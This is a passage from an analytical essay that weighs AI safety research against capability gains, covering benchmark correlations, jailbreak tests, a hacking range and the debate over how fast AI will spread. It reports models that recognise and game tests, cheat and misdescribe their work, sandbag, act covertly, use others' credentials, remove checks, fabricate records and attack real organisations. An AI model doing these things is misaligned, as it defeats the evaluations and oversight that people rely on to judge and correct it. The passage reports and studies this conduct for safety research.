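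Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to separate the two with data. They took 26 chat models and their results on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They converted each result into z, the number of standard deviations above or below the average model, and combined the 12 into one number:

capability score = w_1 × z_1 + … + w_12 × z_12

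Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, weights the tests so that the models' combined scores are spread as widely as possible, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This single score captured 71% of the variation between the models, because a model that does well on one test usually does well on the others. Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, while a Qwen model with only half a billion parameters scored −7.56.

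Ren and colleagues then compared the models' order on this score with their order on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (d_1² + … + d_n²) / [n × (n² − 1)]

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models come in the same order on both lists except that the top two swap places, ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. A high value means that simply building a more capable model would probably raise the safety score. In these results, a higher safety score always means safer behaviour:

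| Benchmark | Property tested | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions on long texts, for oversight research | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions | 33.2% |
| BBQ Ambiguous | Avoiding stereotypes | −37.3% |
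| MACHIAVELLI | Restraint in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so by this measure the first four safety benchmarks are hardly distinguishable from capability tests. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a general improvement in capability as progress on safety. As an example, they say Google DeepMind reported a version of BBQ as a safety metric, though that version correlates with capability at 76.8%.

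The negative correlations matter at least as much to the argument about speed. More capable models echoed their users' opinions more, so waiting for better models would have made this fault worse, and it needed separate work.

Earlier machine learning had the same measurement problem. Ren and colleagues also tested calibration. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it assigns its answers 70% confidence. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, correlated with accuracy at 98.5% across image classifiers and 95.5% across language models, because it rewards correct answers as well as good calibration. A measure of calibration error alone correlated with accuracy at only 15.2% and 20.1%.

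There are several reasons to be cautious about such correlations. Companies with the most computing power may also do the most safety training, so their models could score highly on both kinds of test for separate reasons. Several of the 26 models come from the same families, and all predate the reasoning models and agents that now cause most concern. Ren and colleagues found much the same pattern in 27 models without chat training, but that sample has most of the same limits.

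The result for oversight research seems the least fair. Researchers use hard question sets such as QuALITY to test whether a weaker supervisor can get correct answers from a stronger model. They score the supervisor's performance, while Ren and colleagues measured how many questions a model answers correctly by itself. A high correlation on that measure shows that the questions test ability, which is why researchers chose them, but it doesn't show that the supervision method fails.

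A safety property can matter even if it improves with capability. Patients benefit when a medical model makes fewer errors, whatever caused the improvement. The correlation between a safety score and capability helps researchers decide where extra effort is needed, and developers who reported it next to each score would make exaggerated claims easier to spot.

### When agents do the research

Headcounts become a less useful measure of safety research as AI agents take over more of the work. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack had three investigators, but GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the reading. According to the Singapore Consensus, developers already use AI to automate major parts of their safety and oversight work. If a researcher can direct ten agents, the field's 600 technical researchers could do far more than 600 people working without agents.

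Capability researchers have the same agents, so if agents triple the output of both groups, the ratio of safety to capability research stays the same. Safety's share would grow only if agents were better at safety work than at capability work, and there is reason to suspect the opposite. Agents do best on tasks that can be scored automatically, and capability research has many of these. Some safety tasks can also be scored this way, such as building a filter that blocks a known list of attacks, but no program can reliably score whether a model is hiding something. Agents might also produce capability improvements that look like safety research. For example, an agent told to raise a model's TruthfulQA score might do so by making the model more accurate in general.

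Agents also need chips. According to one of Kahn's sources, a lack of computing power held back the more ambitious ideas of Superalignment, which had about 25 staff. Coefficient Giving now encourages the groups it supports to ask for larger computing budgets.

People also have to check the agents' work. Bengio and colleagues warn in the Singapore Consensus that people may struggle to understand and verify an oversight system made up of AI, a problem METR's investigators already had with GPT-5.6 Sol. Any count of AI labour should therefore include the hours people spend on these checks, which are the part that agents can't increase.

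### How much would be enough?

The counts contradict the version of the fourth premise in which effort on safety is growing slowly. Safety's share of papers at the main conferences rose more than fivefold between 2023 and 2026, and philanthropic funding for safety roughly tripled in a year. Effort on safety is still small compared with spending on capabilities by every measure here, though nobody outside the companies can say how small.

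The right share of the budget for safety research depends on the problem. Bengio and colleagues consider the science comparatively mature for sexual images of children, but common standards and companies that apply them are missing. They add that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. For example, more research would probably not have changed OpenAI's decision to let its hacking test continue after the security alert in June.

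The effort needed also depends on whether results carry over from one model to the next. A filter that works on every later model has to be developed only once, so safety's share of spending can fall without any loss of protection. But if the old tests and safeguards fail on each new model, researchers have to rebuild them every few months, and even a third of the budget might not be enough.

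## Do safety methods keep up with newer models?

The numbers of papers, staff and dollars measure the effort that goes into safety but not its results. Judging the results requires checking whether the methods for restraining, testing and understanding models still work as the models improve.

It is hard to say that ability "outpaces" safety, because the two have no common unit. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a notice from the British science ministry, summarises two findings that AISI published in December 2025. The time AISI's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safeguards had grown about 40-fold between model generations. Meanwhile, the length of some hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. A 40-fold increase is

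log₂(40) ≈ 5.3 doublings

and hacking tasks would need 5.3 × 8, or about 43 months, to grow as much. Taken at face value, the numbers put safety far ahead. But an hour of a tester's time is not comparable with an hour of hacking, and a model needs stronger protection as it becomes able to do more damage.

Observers therefore ask simpler questions: whether safeguards hold against people who try to get around them, whether tests can still tell a stronger model from a weaker one, and whether developers can explain why a model did what it did. Observers can track whether the answers get better or worse over time without putting them on the same scale as ability.

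### Safeguards that take longer to break

A universal jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests that gets a model to answer almost anything its developer wanted it to refuse. AISI's testers once found one within minutes, but they needed several hours with a later generation of models. The extra time would probably deter a casual user, but not a patient expert. AISI got around the safeguards of every system it tested, and protection differed between companies.

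OpenAI reports progress too. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that gets through has thus fallen from 41% to 8.5%. For someone who tries ten times, if each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

Sol: 1 − 0.59¹⁰ ≈ 99%

Astra: 1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

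Attempts aren't independent, because a determined user learns from each refusal, while OpenAI monitors accounts across conversations and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky. The company also wrote and scored the tests itself.

Counts of the hours needed to find a jailbreak are also based on a person doing the searching. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. A program may need much less time to break a safeguard that takes an expert an afternoon. Still, AISI looks for these weaknesses so that companies can fix them, and companies can defend against a published attack more easily than a secret one.

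Users of open-weight models can remove refusals, but a developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. AISI tested this in October 2026 on open-weight protein models and found that it blocked the targeted knowledge selectively, though further training might restore that knowledge. A protein model covers one scientific field, so its developer knows roughly what to remove. Filtering hacking out of a general language model would be much harder, because the model must be trained on the same material to do ordinary programming.

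### Five months to build, five hours to solve

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security company SpecterOps helped, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. To succeed, a model had to obtain an administrator's credential for the research systems. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy contained no deliberate route to the goal. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

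AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

With 12 successes in 12 attempts, luck is a poor explanation. If r is the true success rate, the chance of 12 successes in a row is r¹², which falls below 5% when r is below

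0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78

so GPT-6.2 Astra probably succeeds at this task at least three-quarters of the time.

However, Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration error unintentionally helped the models by giving them access to internal systems at the start, although they still had no login details. Nobody has therefore tested AISI's prediction under the conditions AISI intended. But the error can't easily explain why both Astra models succeeded where Sol failed, since Sol attacked the same network.

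Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic defences but no staff to respond to an attack, and one of the usual Windows protections was disabled for technical reasons. The network was small and used no cloud services, which most real organisations rely on. The NCSC's Peter Haigh cautioned that the result doesn't show that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But AISI called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, larger budgets or a human partner could make the models more effective.

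The Zero Energy test has little room left to show improvement in stronger models. AISI designed it to show whether a model succeeds or fails, and two models have solved it. They still differ in time and cost. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for its successor. AISI plans a new version with better isolation and two starting points, one inside the network and one outside. It had also raised its forecasts of hacking ability throughout 2026, but the models still exceeded them, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

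Other hacking tests have lasted better. The security company Irregular runs FrontierCyber, which asks models to find unknown weaknesses in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular can measure much more progress before this test saturates. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the difficulty labels are an imperfect guide to what is hard for a model. Still, a test with many tasks of varying difficulty usually lasts longer than one with a single goal, and Zero Energy's failure to last does not mean that hacking can no longer be measured.

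Test designers have little time, though. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, roughly half the time AISI needed to build Zero Energy. Companies can also use a model widely in-house before anyone has studied it for long. A critical essay, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, argues that when OpenAI ran 10,000 agents on a model after a few days of training, nobody could know whether the model was aligned.

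A test can mislead even when models have not reached its maximum score. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. It also found that raising the limit on computing power changes both how capable a model seems and how fast the best models appear to improve.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so evaluators may learn little about how the model behaves in ordinary use.

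Models were already good at recognizing tests in 2025. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study that gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work, and human reviewers scored 0.996. The models also mistook some real use for tests.

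Test designers can try to remove the clues. In April 2026 AISI reported on an agent it had placed in a closed environment. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent worked out the organisation's name, inferred who one of its staff was and reconstructed part of its research history.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared results from a test of whether agents respect warnings and restrictions they come across during a task with similar moments in anonymised records of Codex, the company's programming agent. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae. This is the opposite of the usual fear, that a model behaves well only during the test.

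In 57% to 84% of test runs, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, compared with 5% to 24% of real cases. Their success seemed to depend on which test they thought it was. When a model guessed correctly that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% when it thought the test was about prompt injection. A prompt injection is a malicious instruction hidden in material an agent reads. A good agent ignores such instructions, so a model that mistakes a genuine warning for a prompt injection will ignore the warning.

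Models that guess correctly might be better models in general, so Hsu and Arnesen also changed the prompt. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's true purpose raised its score substantially, and telling it a false purpose lowered the score. This is much stronger evidence than the correlation, but it comes from one test and six models from a single company, and the test cases only approximately match real ones.

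The result is reassuring about these agents, but it casts doubt on the test. If the next model is better at guessing what testers want, its score will rise even if it treats warnings in real work as before. OpenAI might then announce progress that hadn't happened. It could also miss real progress if a new model became more suspicious of warnings in tests.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 may show the more familiar pattern, in which a model behaves better when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) put it in an artificial environment that tempts a model to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% after peralice added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without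 the line and 53% with it. Four days earlier, peralice had published a post about models that often kept cheating even when the test was obvious.

On peralice's whole benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, and the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, about 30%. Peralice first suspected that the scoring software had wrongly flagged Fable 5.2 for cheating, then found that the model had misdescribed its own solutions. Fable 5.2 also exploited a flawed scoring rule on an ordinary programming task. Peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, but it suggests that some of the improvement may be limited to situations that look like traps.

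Some models may deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. In its 2026 risk report, Anthropic considered the possibility that a model might do this because it had qualms about the task, or because a low score could get it released with less monitoring. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company conceded that its models may notice tests more consistently than researchers can detect. Anthropic builds some tests from real internal transcripts so that models are less likely to recognise them as tests, and it doesn't rely on behavioural tests alone.

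OpenAI's best answer so far is to build the test from real use. The company's paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a simulation of the conditions a model will meet after release. The new model judged that it was being tested about as rarely in the simulation as in real use, and the company could predict before release how often the model would misbehave. In 11 cases, the rate of a type of misbehaviour had changed by at least half since the previous model. The simulation's estimate was closer to the true rate than the previous model's rate was in 8 of them.

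This method handles common faults better than rare ones, because a sample of ordinary conversations gives a model few chances to do something catastrophic. It is also harder to use with agents, because the simulation has to invent the replies of websites, databases and other tools, and a model may detect contradictions between them. OpenAI says its models get better at this with each generation, so a simulation that works on one model may not work on the next.

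### Looking inside the network

Interpretability could avoid the problem, because a researcher who examines a network's internal workings doesn't have to rely only on its behaviour. In the Othello experiment, researchers changed a network's moves by altering its internal representation of the board, which showed that this approach can work in a small model.

For language models, researchers often start with h, the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next at a given moment. They train a second, simpler network to rewrite it as a sum of patterns:

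h ≈ f_1 × v_1 + … + f_k × v_k

Each v is a fixed pattern, and each f measures how strongly that pattern is present. Most f values are zero at any moment, so a researcher can look at the texts that make one of them large and guess what its pattern represents. The researcher can then test the guess by subtracting f_i × v_i from h, which suppresses pattern i while the rest of the network runs as usual.

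Anthropic applied this method to evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, summarises the results. Patterns related to fake or suspicious content had grown stronger during training. When researchers suppressed such patterns, the share of test runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 80% to between 0% and 40%, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%.

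So the model's perfect score depended partly on recognising the test. The experiment also gave a rough estimate of the effect, which researchers could not have got by asking the model. Even with the patterns suppressed, the model behaved well in at least 91% of cases. The method is less useful when researchers don't know what to look for. In some versions of the experiment, the model's output also still mentioned the test in 40% of runs.

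Explaining a particular decision by a frontier model is harder. After the attack on Hugging Face, investigators inferred the agents' motives from what the agents had written, and disagreed about what those motives were. Developers depend heavily on such written reasoning, which is easier to read than a network's numbers, but they have to trust that it reflects what the model is doing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a study by AISI, found that many of the properties people rely on to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

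### Where behaviour has improved

Developers have also reduced some kinds of misbehaviour, occasionally by a lot. In 2025 OpenAI trained versions of its o3 and o4-mini models to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. Covert actions, in which a model hides what it is doing, fell from 13% to 0.4% of tests for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, though rare but serious failures remained.

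OpenAI warned that some of the improvement might come from greater awareness of being tested. Longterm Wiki reports that o3's evaluation awareness rose from 2.3% to 4.5% after this training. If those figures come from comparable tests, the 2.2-point rise is too small to explain the 12.6-point fall in covert actions. It remains possible that models recognise a test without mentioning it.

Models from different developers vary widely in how often they game their score instead of doing the task. According to Fakti.bg's report on the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a comparison by the AI security company Gray Swan, the rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. All of these are recent models, so high ability doesn't have to come with a high rate of cheating.

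A company can do well on some aspects of safety and poorly on others. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was among the hardest models to manipulate with planted instructions, which worked on it 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for an Nvidia model. Developers with poor scores could presumably improve a great deal by learning from those with good scores, without any new science.

However, the scores depend a good deal on the test. Gray Swan found the same rate of gaming for Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, while peralice found that Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often. Gray Swan's figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from only 25 scenarios. A model can do well on one test and badly on another, so a low rate is weak evidence about its behavior in untested situations.

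Developers also use evidence other than low scores. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes how the company watches models during training and internal use, and gives auditing agents large amounts of computing power to search for faults. These audits found models that had used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that stood in their way and fabricated records without telling the user. Although these are faults in the models, finding them is evidence that the auditing works.

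Early in 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its own model Claude Opus 4.6 as very low but not negligible. That rating relies partly on behavioural tests that a model may recognise as tests. OpenAI, by contrast, gave GPT-6 Astra its highest danger rating for hacking.

### The outside verdicts

Outside bodies have mostly concluded that safety is behind, but they look at different things. The Future of Life Institute asks independent experts to grade companies on their policies, testing and plans. In its December 2025 index, the best overall grade among eight companies was a C+, which went to Anthropic and OpenAI. None got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that is smarter than people. These grades reflect what the experts think companies should be doing, and don't show whether a safeguard that worked last year still works. The institute is also not a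 neutral judge, since it organised the 2023 call for a pause.

Stanford's *AI Index 2026* finds that nearly all leading developers publish their models' scores on tests of ability, but their reporting on safety and fairness is patchy. A company may do good safety work without publishing it, so missing scores don't prove that its safeguards are poor, but they leave outsiders unable to check.

AISI has better evidence than either, because it tests frontier models itself, often before release. Its directors wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 29 November 2026) that they believed AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" without a change of direction. They also said they "remain highly uncertain" about this, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control,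 calls for global action*.

The letter makes a firmer claim about existing methods, that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". This is easier to defend than the forecast because the difficulties with tests and monitoring support it directly, but it does not show that the methods will fail. AISI had found safeguards improving a year earlier, and Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported that none of the models AISI had tested by then had shown spontaneous harmful behaviour. AISI could no longer say that by the end of 2026, after an incident in its own testing in which agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

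The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of published research by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI changes faster than researchers can gather solid evidence about its risks. Governments that act early may commit to measures that don't work, but if they wait for proof, they may leave people unprotected.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, had described the same choice and proposed a way to soften it. He thought that mature research on AI risk could easily take decades, so companies should adopt rough precautions early and keep revising them as they find failures, much as they do with their products. He suggested that critics judge companies less by the rigor of their first rules than by how often they revise those rules and whether they answer the questions the rules leave open.

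Karnofsky's approach of revising safety measures makes sense for a jailbreak filter, because a developer can see the filter fail, repair it and try again with limited harm. It works less well for a failure that would be unacceptable even once. Revision can also weaken a rule, as it did when Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause. The approach therefore needs someone outside the company to check whether each revision improves protection.

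Governments differ in how much they spend on AI safety checks. The American counterpart of AISI receives about $10 million a year, an eighth of AISI's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. Burnham wants the G20 countries to use their November 2027 summit to sign an agreement on human control and independent oversight of AI, though he acknowledges that the world can't wait that long to act.

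## Is fast progress a danger in itself, and is it particular to language models?

Burnham's agreement would come almost a year after he called for it, and language models will have improved by then. How much the delay matters depends on how far protection improves over the same period.

### Level and speed

The danger at any moment depends on what models can do and how well people can protect themselves. How quickly the models gained those abilities makes no difference by itself. If every company stopped training tomorrow, GPT-6.2 Astra could still break into a network like Zero Energy. AlphaZero went from random moves to superhuman chess within hours, and it posed no danger to anyone.

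Speed adds to the danger when people need time to respond and ability keeps growing while they do. Suppose a government takes T months to make a rule, and some ability doubles every d months. By the time the rule takes effect, the ability has grown by a factor of

2^(T / d)

METR's time horizon has doubled roughly every 4 months since 2024. If the process takes 18 months, an ability growing at that rate increases about 23-fold (2^4.5). At the older rate of one doubling every 7 months, it increases about 6-fold.

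| Time to double | Growth during an 18-month process | Growth during a 6-month process |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 23-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 7 months | 5.9-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 12 months | 2.8-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 24 months | 1.7-fold | 1.2-fold |

Only the ratio of T to d matters, so halving the time it takes to make rules helps exactly as much as halving the speed of progress. Someone could therefore accept all the proponents' claims about speed and conclude that governments should make rules faster, rather than that companies should slow down.

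Rules that name a fixed level of ability go out of date fastest. If models can complete one-hour tasks when work on a rule begins, and the rule requires tests with two-hour tasks, those tests will be far too easy 18 months later. A rule that requires outsiders to test each new model with the best tests available stays useful longer, although somebody has to keep building the tests.

The European Union had a similar problem with its AI Act. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal put the strictest duties on high-risk uses. General-purpose models have no fixed use, so the proposal effectively exempted their developers, according to the AI Now Institute. By the end of 2022 the Council, which represents the member states, wanted some requirements for these developers but left the details to the Commission. The European Parliament was still considering its own version in 2023. The breadth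 of the models caused at least as much trouble here as the speed of progress, because faster lawmakers would still have had to decide who is responsible for a system without a set purpose.

For some harms, T is much shorter because the law already exists. According to the AI Now Institute, the US Federal Trade Commission can already act if a company uses generative AI for fraud, causes substantial injury with it or makes false claims about what it can do. Laws on discrimination and intellectual property may apply too. The institute warns that treating these models as if no existing law covered them mostly helps the industry, because it delays enforcement. Speed therefore adds little to the danger of a biased hiring program, which was illegal in many places before language models existed, and more to the danger of harms that nobody has yet worked out how to defend against.

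### Longer tasks and greater danger

A 23-fold increase in time horizon doesn't make a model 23 times as dangerous. METR measures the length of mostly software tasks, and harm may depend on passing a particular threshold. AISI's simulated network The Last Ones takes a person about 20 hours to break into. A model whose horizon grows from one minute to 23 minutes is still far from being able to complete that attack, while a fourfold increase from 10 hours to 40 could make a great difference. Growth beyond that adds little to this danger. Making a virus requires handling cells and DNA in a laboratory, which METR's software tasks don't test.

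Whether a 50% success rate is enough also depends on the user. A hospital needs nearly every answer to be right, but a hacker may need only one attempt to work. If each attempt has an independent 3.5% chance of success, thirty attempts give a 66% chance of at least one success. In *Are large language models worth it?*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) gives an example from CyberGym, a benchmark of about a thousand programs with known weaknesses. The best model found roughly 13% of the weaknesses when the benchmark came out. Later in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 66% with thirty attempts at each. The two figures aren't a fair measure of progress, since the second includes the extra attempts. But Carlini argues that counting the best of thirty is legitimate for this kind of work, because an attacker can easily tell which attempt succeeded. METR's horizon therefore understates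 the danger when an attacker can fail without consequences, and may overstate it when one failed attempt alerts the defenders.

Defenders can use the same ability as attackers. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that automatic tools have for years been "superhuman" at finding software weaknesses. Anyone can download these tools, yet they have mainly helped defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do. If both sides get and use a new ability equally quickly, its growth need not favour attackers.

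Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the balance between attack and defence has failed before. When computer worms first spread across the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Kapoor and Narayanan also expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk from AI. These organisations take the longest to install fixes, so they have the most to lose from fast progress.

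### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor also made the best-known objection to worrying about speed. Their April 2025 essay, "AI as Normal Technology", compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. Their guide to the essay, in the newsletter of the same name, explains that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it. A new ability is a long way from affecting society, and people can intervene at many points in between. "So we don't have to fret as much about the speed of capability development", they write.

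If they are right, the first four steps of the argument could all be true without supporting the fifth. Narayanan's slides based on the essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the stages with programming. Language models are the new method, and an AI code editor is a product based on it. Early adopters then use the editor to make simple apps for themselves. In the last stage, people adapt more widely and software becomes extremely personal. Each stage has its own speed limit. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes the last stage as changes to processes, organisations, laws and norms. A better model does not bring about any of these changes by itself.

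The economic evidence mostly supports them so far. Thompson (2026) points out in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, American growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. Employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose work had seemed easy to automate. Narayanan and Kapoor add that almost a year after OpenAI first offered reasoning models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users tried one on any given day.

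*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the group behind *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project, replies that the most aggressive users set the pace and that cautious institutions matter less. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their hospitals' involvement. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The surveys asked about different things, and neither shows how often a doctor followed bad advice. But both sides can agree that a doctor can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, while a hospital needs months of meetings to buy a program that detects sepsis.

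Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong for employment and productivity, where a company has to reorganise its work before much changes. It is much weaker for deliberate harm, and they don't apply it there. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything, and they propose societal resilience as the answer to misuse.

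Harm can also come before a product exists. One of the two models whose agents attacked Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI was testing and did not plan to release. If a test with tens of thousands of agents counts as deployment, the claim that risks arise at deployment still holds, but then there is no long delay between development and deployment, which was supposed to give society time.

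The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe can also make fast progress more dangerous. They mention that American air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, and they partly blame the federal government's weak record on resilience on decades of accumulating veto points. If institutions take that long to adopt useful technology, they may take as long to adopt protection against harmful uses, which would make T large in the formula above.

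One of their predictions already looks doubtful. They proposed that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interest. But in Hackenburg and colleagues' fundraising experiment, Claude raised about three times as much extra money as professional canvassers. The experiment isn't a clean test of the prediction, since a donor may want to help a charity.

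They also acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI starts to improve itself, though they think limits outside the technology would still hold. The AI Futures Project regards this as the main disagreement. An AI company can use its own model in research without waiting for others to adopt it, and Anthropic and OpenAI already do so widely. Nobody knows whether the resulting acceleration will sustain itself. Until that is settled, "AI as Normal Technology" doesn't defeat the argument from speed, but narrows it to the harms that a few people or agents can cause without wider adoption.

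*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply posted on an online forum, argues that a transformation can be slow and still differ in kind from earlier ones. That is true, but slow change would at least give people time to notice the difference.

### Ordinary skill at a low price

In 2019, OpenAI invited researchers to a dinner to discuss the implications of GPT-2, and Carlini went on behalf of Google to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini (2025) says he was right that GPT-2 would do no damage, but for the wrong reason. He says the model was too incompetent to do any, and that the people who worried about later models had a point. He expects a lot of harm from models that are no more skilled than people.

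His main example is spear phishing, in which a criminal studies a victim and then writes a message that seems to come from a boss, a friend or a bank. The research can take hours or days, so it usually pays only for wealthy targets. If preparing each message costs c and a share p of victims fall for it, the criminal breaks even when the average loss per successful fraud is

c / p

Suppose a criminal spends $200 researching each target and one target in 50 pays. To make a profit, the criminal needs more than $10,000 from each person who pays. If a language model can do the same research just as well, but no better, for 50 cents, anything over $25 is enough, and almost anyone becomes worth defrauding.

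Carlini estimated that models had become 100 times cheaper in three years. METR's chart doesn't show this kind of fast progress, and limiting the strongest models would do little to stop it. Carlini makes a similar argument about surveillance. In 1900, a government that wanted to follow a dissident needed a team of people on the street. Machine learning without language models can already track one person across thousands of cameras, but somebody still has to make sense of the material. A language model can do that work too, and it won't leak the story to a newspaper as a person might.

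Lower prices also help defenders, since a bank can use the same models to look for suspicious messages. Carlini's argument is still a good answer to people who see no danger below human-level intelligence. It is a weaker argument for slowing frontier development, because the models needed for much of this harm already exist.

Carlini hopes that people will respond to smaller harms and so prepare for larger ones. He concedes that this plan fails if models go from generally capable to superhuman in days or weeks. He also recognises that politics may move more slowly than technology, so courts might still be debating how far AI companies are liable for a rise in attacks when better models arrive.

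### Harms of earlier systems

Single-task systems have caused serious harm. Carlini cites the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar, in which social media played a "determining role", according to the chairman of the United Nations' fact-finding mission. Recommender systems choose which posts people see on social media. Police have arrested innocent people after face recognition software matched them to the wrong photograph. In May 2010, automated trading deepened a crash in American share prices that was largely over within an hour. In 2022, researchers reported that a model for designing medicines could also propose large numbers of highly toxic molecules.

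The documented harm in Myanmar was far worse than anything in the evidence on language models so far. This defeats the claim that earlier machine learning was safe enough to ignore. The differences lie in who can cause the harm and how many kinds of harm one system can do:

| System | Main danger | Who can use it | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender system | Spreading harmful content | The platform that runs it | The platform |
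| Face recognition | Wrongful arrests, surveillance | Organisations with cameras and photographs | The organisation or its supplier |
| Trading algorithm | Disrupting a market | Trading firms | The firm; an exchange can also halt trading |
| Drug-design model | Proposing toxic molecules | People with some training in chemistry | Nobody, once copies circulate |
| Closed language model | Many kinds of misuse and error | Anyone who can write a request | The developer |
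| Open-weight language model | Many kinds of misuse and error | Anyone with suitable hardware or a hosting service | Nobody |

Language models differ from earlier machine learning in their breadth and ease of use. The owner of a recommender system, for example, doesn't let strangers decide what it should do. Low cost is less distinctive, because recommending one more video also costs almost nothing. But language models are unusual in cheaply doing work that used to need a person who could read, write and plan.

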